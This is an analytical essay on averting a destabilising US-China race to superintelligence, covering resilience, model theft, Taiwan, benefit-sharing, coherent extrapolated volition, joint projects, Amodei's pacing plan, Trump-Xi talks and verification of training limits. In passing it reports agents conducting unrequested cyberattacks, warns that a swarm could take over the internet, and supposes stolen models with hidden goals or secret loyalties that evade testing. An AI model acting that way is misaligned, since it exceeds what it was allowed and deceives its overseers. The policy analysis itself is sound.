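In the 1950s American bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them. That gave the United States a reason to launch them quickly in a crisis. Once it had missiles in submarines and hardened silos, it could still retaliate after an attack, so it had less need to act on a doubtful warning. It also mattered less if the Soviet Union built a better missile first.

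In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A state that could survive its rival's success would have less reason to race recklessly or to attack.

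Mazarr proposes a related strategy in more practical detail. The United States would spread out and hide parts of its AI infrastructure, strengthen the buildings, defend them against hacking and physical attack, and keep spare capacity. It would protect power grids and other essential systems, improve cybersecurity everywhere, and train people to keep services running when some of the technology fails. It would also watch the progress of China's AI projects closely, formally promise not to attack them, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind.

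In the numerical example, these measures remove most of the reason to attack. Suppose the rival has dispersed its data centres so well that an attack would cut the chance of domination only from 60 per cent to 55. If attacking carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, it would raise the total danger to 64 per cent, so the state would do better to hold back. Defences at home would also help by making domination less likely.

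A state can start most of this without its rival's agreement. It can also start before anyone knows how powerful AI will become, since a power grid that can withstand hacking is useful regardless.

These measures can also frighten a rival. If the United States protects its data centres and China can't protect itself against American AI, China can no longer sabotage an American project but still has to fear the result. Resilience is therefore most stabilising if both countries have it. Hidden data centres are also harder to inspect, and spreading a model over more sites gives spies more places to steal it from.

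Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give a trailing state time to adapt. The case for resilience is much weaker if he is wrong. An intelligence explosion could turn a six-month lead into a five-year one, as in the earlier example, and a country that needed three years to replace vulnerable equipment in its power grid would be too slow. But several of the measures Fearon recommends for nuclear forces, such as decoys and better-isolated command systems, need no advanced AI, so a state could have them ready beforehand. Resilience is therefore more convincing as a way to preserve independence than as a way to prevent all serious harm.

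### Stealing the winner's technology

CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI or reverse engineer it if China builds it first. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. Theft is attractive to the country that is behind because it destroys nothing, is easier to deny than an air strike, and gives that country the technology instead of merely delaying its rival.

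The United States may not be very good at stealing Chinese models. According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), Stokes conceded that the American government and its intelligence agencies had for decades not organised themselves to steal technical secrets. Recruiting people inside Chinese laboratories would take time, so a state that waited until China had AGI would probably be too late. A stolen model could also have hidden goals or a secret loyalty to its original owners, and a government rushing to catch up might use it before checking for either.

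Katzke and Futerman point out that the leader's security against theft affects the risk of attack. If spies can copy the leader's models, the rival can keep up without a war, but the leader loses the advantage it was racing for. If the leader's security stops the spies, the rival has to consider force. Gathering everything in one well-guarded place may also make the leader more vulnerable, since a single attack could then destroy it all.

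### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those American companies use to train their models. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence could therefore try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan or destroying its chip factories. This would be extremely dangerous, but it might look safer than bombing data centres on American soil, because no treaty obliges the United States to defend the island.

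China also claims Taiwan as its own territory. Fear of losing the AI race could strengthen the case for an attack that some Chinese leaders already wanted for other reasons. American officials might not be able to tell which motive mattered more, and might see even a limited blockade as an attempt to win the race. Lawfare describes both countries' AGI ambitions as one reason Taiwan's chip industry could become a target, though China's closed political system makes its leaders' views hard to judge.

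An attack on Taiwan would not stop an American project quickly, because American companies would keep the chips they had and could continue training models as new supplies ran out. If superintelligence were months away, an attack would probably come too late. If it were five or ten years away, the loss of new chips could decide who built it. A Chinese government that wanted to slow the American project this way would therefore have to attack long before it could know that the attack was necessary.

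The United States could reduce China's temptation to attack Taiwan by making more advanced chips at home. But the move takes years, and China would know that the longer it waited, the less an attack would damage American AI. The United States might also become less willing to defend Taiwan once it no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

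## Ways to make being first matter less

Hardened power grids and scattered data centres would help a country coexist with a rival that had already built a superintelligence. Governments could also limit what the rival gains by building it, so that coming second is less of a disadvantage.

### Promises from the leader

The easiest method is for the leading state to promise to share the benefits of AI and leave other countries alone. A rival that believed the promise would lose much of its reason to race.

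In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that an entente of democracies offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him calling this offer "the carrot" and military superiority "the stick". He hoped that more and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries were better off taking the same bargain than competing.

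The bargain could easily appeal to Kenya, which has little chance of building powerful AI itself and would gain new medicines and faster growth. It is less attractive to a country that might win. Suppose a government values winning at 1 and being dominated at 0, and the leader offers it benefits worth 0.5. If the government has a 40 per cent chance of winning the race, it should accept only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the leader will keep its word. If its chance of winning is 10 per cent, it needs to be only more than 20 per cent sure.

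China has reason to be less than 80 per cent sure. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A state with a decisive advantage in AI would find it even easier to break such a promise.

The entente also doesn't promise the Chinese government what it would most want, which is to stay in power. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a plan to use AI to defeat autocracies' censorship and help democratise them. Many Chinese citizens might welcome that, but the Communist Party would have to accept the bargain, and its leaders would see it as a plan to remove them from power. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". A narrower promise not to interfere in China's politics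 would be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would disappoint people who support the entente in order to spread democracy.

A leader can make its promise more believable by keeping part of it early. If it insists on staying ahead, it can irrevocably share what its AI produces, but not the AI itself. If American AI discovers a cure for a disease and the United States publishes it, nobody can take the cure back. But if other countries use a model on American computers, they know the United States can cut them off. Giving them the weights would remove that power, but it would also give away the American lead.

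### An AI that takes no side

The builder could instead design a superintelligence that doesn't favour its builder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

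Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help Fred wouldn't simply hand him box A. The superintelligence would correct everybody's mistakes in a similar way, including their moral mistakes. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, at least under the rules Yudkowsky first suggested. If people's wishes were too confused to predict, it would shut down safely.

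One of the proposal's seven stated aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", which is the procedure the AI starts with and may later replace. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilful enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of making a moral mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, so they would do better to tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world's wishes, in the hope that people who knew more would come to accept Islam. He could give them the same advice for his own reasons, so neither side would need to fight over who wrote the program.

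If American and Chinese builders both followed that advice, they would start from the same eight billion people, and it would matter much less which country finished first. But Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two such careful projects would still have something to fight over. The choice of procedure could still affect the result, and he thought the programmers would have a large influence whether or not they wanted it.

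Nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends trying this only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and no laboratory has good grounds for that confidence. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge. If they don't, the AI might find so little agreement that it does almost nothing, and governments would be free to resume the race.

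Rulers may also dislike the idea because the procedure would consult 1.4 billion Chinese people and 340 million Americans rather than the Party and the president. Even if it removed citizens' reason to fear a foreign victory, it could give every government a new reason to fear losing power.

Someone then has to check the design. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure this was wise, because even a good future might horrify someone from the present, much as interracial marriage would have horrified many Americans in 1800. Rival states would also have trouble choosing the judge. If the United States chose, China would have little reason to trust the answer, and if each country chose its own, either judge could block the project.

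China would also have to know that the AI in the American data centre was the one whose design it had approved. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, and a secret loyalty might go undetected in every test, so Chinese engineers would probably have to watch the training from beginning to end. They would probably have to do the same for a more modest design, an AI trained to refuse to help any state dominate another, although that design wouldn't require a theory of what humankind wants.

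### Building it together

If states have to watch each other's AI training anyway, they could run one project together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggest copying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

Intelsat began in 1964 and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment, which gave the American member 61 per cent. On important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so a decision needed 73.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make important ones alone. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Such a scheme appeals to a leading country because it brings partners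 and money in return for giving up control gradually.

But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project modeled on Intelsat might reassure Britain and Japan but leave China more worried, because China would face several rich countries instead of one.

The United States meant its 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy to include the Soviet Union. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The plan's designers wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and still have the plants on theirs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a rule that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

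The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The Soviet Union also had few allies in the United Nations and didn't want to lose its veto. The plan would have left it without a bomb while the Americans still knew how to make one.

An AI project could adapt these rules. For example, the United States and China could each hold 35 per cent of the votes, with several smaller states sharing the other 30. If starting a large training run required 70 per cent, either country could block it. If stopping a run required only 35 per cent, either could stop it alone. The project could also encrypt the finished weights and split the key among the United States, China and a neutral country. A government that seized the computers on its territory would then get a file it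 couldn't read. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, so the project would still have to guard the chips that do this.

Rules that make it easy to stop a training run also let governments obstruct one for unrelated reasons. China could halt a run to get concessions over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same over trade. That risk may be worth accepting if loss of control is the main danger, but the delays would be very frustrating for people waiting for a cancer drug.

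The strongest objection to a joint project is that it would teach the weaker side how to build the technology. Chinese engineers would learn the best American methods and could use them in a secret project at home. Joint ownership would partly reduce this risk, because China would have less to gain from a secret project if it already had a share in the joint one, and less computing power for it if it had to contribute its best chips. Even so, the United States would give up most of its lead at the start. American officials have little reason to do that while they think the lead is safe, and by the time they think it is about to disappear, China may no longer need the deal.

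### Slowing down while staying ahead

Agreed pacing requires less trust than a joint project because each country keeps its own laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

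His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check its safety work and report incidents, as supervisors inside some banks do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
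3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing would mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

Amodei did not want to slow down enough to fall behind China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the rule as follows: companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

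The plan depends on the request for chip controls. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic put the American lead in the summer at only six to nine months. If the United States slowed down by a year and China didn't, China would be ahead by three to six months. The plan works only if the United States first lengthens its lead or China agrees to slow down too.

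In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the field as a whole advances. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait would cut the pace by about a third, or by less if the laboratory could do other work in the meantime. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and still wanted to seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls. In early December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last.

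### Does pacing help China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open models that everyone else builds on. Leavy argues that the plan would harm the United States in both contests. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can do that once its weights are public.

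The point about open models is a sound commercial objection, but it is less relevant to who will control a superintelligence, since a country that builds its hospitals' software on Qwen does not give China military power by doing so. The more serious worry is that nobody knows the size of the lead. If Washington thinks it is nine months ahead but is only three months ahead, slowing down by six months will put it three months behind China.

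Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Amodei backs three bills meant to slow China. An American pause would also slow Chinese laboratories somewhat if they rely partly on copying American models, because those models would stop improving. If China's progress fell to half speed during a six-month pause, the American lead would shrink by three months instead of six.

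### Does pacing provoke China?

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but worries about how Beijing would see an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He also finds a contradiction in the September essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon of the state when discussing China. Amodei can answer that both are possible, and he does mention both in the case of China. Still, it is odd to give a nation's lead so much weight if nobody can be sure of controlling the AI that nation builds.

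China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the essay to Anthropic's fear of competition. Xiang's complaint is harder to dismiss than the People's Daily criticism, because Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its proposals wrong.

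American officials have argued that America's lead in AI makes China more willing to talk. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that this lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favor pressure, but they think China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to obtain limits that bind both countries.

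The disagreement is about whether the United States would ever relax its controls. If it will keep restricting chips whatever China does, the restrictions give China no reason to make an agreement. Offering to ease them in return for inspections and a slower pace could help to win one, but easing them would shrink the American lead. Amodei wants both the agreement and the controls. China might accept that if it feared losing control of AI enough to slow down for its own sake. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some people near the top of the Party have begun to think about that risk, but a single article is weak evidence to base a policy on.

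### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything.

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi then visited Washington and called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Accounts of what they agreed differ. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes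 only a decision to keep talking and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel, and Amodei's November essay credits the White House with establishing an incident hotline. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

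Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without discussing what the word meant, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents as taking different positions.

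Xi's public statements are compatible with guardrails, but they don't commit China to any specific limit. Trump's phrase could cover anything from a hotline to a ban on certain training runs, and his rejection of global regulation makes a hotline more likely. A hotline would still be useful, because after an accident with an AI system each government could explain that it was not attacking the other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August. But a hotline wouldn't slow AI development, and neither country has announced that it will delay any model because of these talks.

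### Checking that the other side has slowed down

A limit on training runs would require each country to know where the other's advanced chips are and how they are used. Large data centres are hard to hide because their buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could check these data centres against records of chip production and sales to look for missing chips.

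In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to verify the log. They would only need to check a sample of the chips. Inspectors who examined 100 of a country's registered chips at random would miss a forbidden run less than 1 per cent of the time if it used 5 per cent of those chips, and about 37 per cent of the time if it used 1 per cent. Sampling wouldn't find a run that used only smuggled or unregistered chips, so inspectors would also need spies and whistleblowers.

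The limit would have to fall as methods improved. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, as assumed earlier, after two years a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start.

Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would be harder to check. The same data centre can serve customers or run models that do AI research, so inspectors would have to see what the models were working on. Embedded evaluators could do that inside an American company. But each government would be reluctant to let the other's evaluators into its best laboratories, because they could learn the methods they were sent to limit.

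Inspectors can sometimes check one fact without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The Americans examined containers leaving the factory that were large enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not tour the factory itself. An AI agreement could use devices that report the size of a training run but not its data or code. Both sides would have to trust the devices, and each would want to take some apart first.

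Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for the United Nations to begin work on such methods before the next major leap in AI, and to help create a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. A neutral body could see things that the United States and China would not show each other. But either country could veto any Security Council attempt to punish it, so the body's main power would be to announce publicly that one of them had cheated.

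Detecting a hidden project quickly matters more as AI takes over AI research. A project that escaped notice for six weeks would gain six weeks of progress at today's pace, but more than a year's worth if AI made research ten times as fast. An agreement would be easier to enforce if the two governments made it before research sped up, but until then each may hope to win without one.
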